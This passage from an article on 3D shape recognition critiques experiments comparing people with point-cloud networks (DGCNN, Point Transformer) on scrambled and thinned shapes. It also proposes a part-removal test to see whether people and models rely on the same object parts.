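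where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all choices of the $m$ other regions. If two regions matter jointly only when most of the object is present, the network is using a large structure. Shen and colleagues tested five networks, including DGCNN, and concluded that most of them rely mainly on small, local structures. The weakness of this test is that when $m$ is small, nearly all the points are heaped at the centre, so the strongest evidence for local reliance comes from the strangest inputs.

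### Scrambled parts

In their third experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the parts of each object but changed their arrangement. They used planes, cars, chairs, lamps and tables from a collection with labelled parts, and split any part that held more than 30% of the points, which gave 3 to 12 pieces per object. They put one piece at the centre, moved each of the others to a random position around it, and rescaled the result to a standard size.

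The team kept only scrambled shapes to which a model gave the same label as the original, choosing 50 objects with DGCNN and 50 with Point Transformer. This selection guarantees that a model's answers don't change on its own set, so its score there is meaningless. The team therefore tested each model on the shapes selected with the other, and showed both sets to 85 people.

| Shapes selected using | People | DGCNN | Point Transformer |
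|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN's answers | 70.0% | fixed by the selection | 64% |
| Point Transformer's answers | 75.2% | 74% | fixed by the selection |

People scored 97.5% on the intact objects, so the arrangement of parts matters to them. It mattered most for tables, where accuracy fell from 95.4% to 44.7% on one set and 57.6% on the other, and least for planes, where it fell by about 11 points. A wing is recognisable even in the wrong place, but a flat slab and some rods could come from many kinds of furniture.

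Fu and colleagues infer from DGCNN's 74% accuracy and Point Transformer's 64% that Point Transformer relies more on global shape. But the models were tested on different shapes, and people also scored 5 percentage points lower on the set given to Point Transformer. Each set had only 50 shapes, so the difference between the models is 37 correct answers versus 32, which could easily be due to chance.

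The selection also makes the human scores hard to interpret. A model sensitive to arrangement will keep its label only on mild scrambles, which are easier for people too. This might be why people did better on Point Transformer's set. If so, their scores indirectly support Fu and colleagues' conclusion. A proper test would use a single set of scrambled shapes, chosen without regard to either model's output.

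Scrambling rearranges a shape's parts without removing any, so it isn't a lesion of parts. It shows whether recognition depends on how the parts are arranged, but doesn't identify which parts matter. For example, a model could fail on a scrambled chair because it needs the back above the seat or the legs below the seat.

### Matching errors and removing model components

For each experiment, the team also counted how often people and models mistook each category for each of the others, then correlated the people's counts with the models' counts.

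| Correlation with people's errors | Point Transformer | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Thinned shapes, upright | 0.748 (p < 0.001) | 0.474 (p < 0.001) |
| Block-like shapes | 0.431 (p < 0.001) | 0.247 (p = 0.019) |
| Scrambled parts | 0.242 (p = 0.305) | −0.014 (p = 0.955) |

Point Transformer's errors were closer to people's on the thinned and block-like shapes. On the scrambled shapes, neither model's errors correlated significantly with people's, so that experiment gives no good evidence that either model errs as people do. It was also a weak test, because five categories allow only 20 kinds of confusion, and a correlation based on 20 values must exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that people and a model use the same parts, because both could confuse stools with tables, which look alike, for different reasons.

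Across all conditions of the three experiments, Point Transformer's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.618 and DGCNN's at 0.534. Fu and colleagues report this difference as highly significant. But the p-values they give for the separate correlations imply only about 19 conditions, and with so few, a difference of 0.08 would ordinarily be well within the range expected by chance.

They then lesioned the models instead of the input, training versions of Point Transformer that each lacked one component. Removing attention or position encoding slightly lowered accuracy on thinned shapes, while removing the stages that thin the point cloud lowered it much more when points were sparse. Adding such stages to DGCNN raised its accuracy on shapes with 20% of their points from 48.6% to 82.9%. This is the paper's clearest result and good evidence that the thinning stages make a model tolerant of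 sparse input, but it doesn't show which parts of a chair the model uses.

### A direct test

To find out whether people and a point-cloud model rely on the same parts, an experimenter would have to remove chosen parts from both. Such a test could work as follows:

1. Find the parts people depend on, by showing random portions of each surface, as in Bubbles.
2. Rank the same regions for the model, for example by deleting each one in turn.
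3. Make four damaged versions of each shape, all missing the same number of points. They lack the parts people depend on, the model's highest-ranked parts, its lowest-ranked parts, or random parts that match the others in clustering and distance from the centre.
4. Give every version to the model and to new participants, none of whom sees the same object twice.
5. Record which category each of them chooses, as well as whether it is correct.

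If a model relies on the same parts of a shape as people do, removing those parts should lower accuracy for both more than removing random parts does. If removing the model's highest-ranked parts lowers only the model's accuracy, the model is using evidence that people don't need. Removing its lowest-ranked parts tests whether people need something the model ignores. Recording the chosen category helps when the removal turns a chair into a stool, because people will call it a stool too.

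The experiment would need a moderate number of participants. With 70 objects in five versions (four damaged and one intact), 100 people who each judged every object once would provide 20 answers for each version of each object. Fu and colleagues' three experiments used 247 people. If each removal were small, enough points would remain for models that need a minimum number, so the experimenter could delete points instead of moving or copying them.

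No published study appears to have run this full test on point clouds. In the chair experiment described earlier, Achlioptas and colleagues removed the parts that speakers had named, but tested only the model on the damaged chairs. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compares models with more than 300 people and includes some eye tracking, but uses images instead of point clouds.

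Recordings of where people look on 3D objects could supply a first map of the parts people rely on. Pahari and Kumain (2026), in *Learning Human Visual Attention on 3D Surfaces through Geometry-Queried Semantic Priors*, use three collections of these recordings to train and test a program that predicts where people look. They point out that a figure's eyes attract attention even though they are only shallow dents, so a ranking based on surface shape alone would miss them. As with photographs, though, people may look at parts they don't need.

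In *Interpretable point cloud classification using multiple instance learning*, De Vries, Naidoo and colleagues come close to running the model's half of the test. They used scans of blood vessels in the brain, some of which have an aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel wall, that has been annotated. Their networks give each point a score. They measured how much more the network's support for its answer fell when they removed the highest-scored points than when they removed random ones, and separately how well the scores matched the annotations (1 would be a perfect match). With a transformer, their best method got 18.2 on removal and 0.61 on agreement, against 6.5 and 0.32 for Zheng and colleagues' method. The method that better identified the points the network depended on also matched the annotations better, which suggests that the network uses the bulge. Deleting the annotated bulge, with a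 matched stretch of healthy vessel as the control, would test this directly, and doctors could judge the same altered scans.
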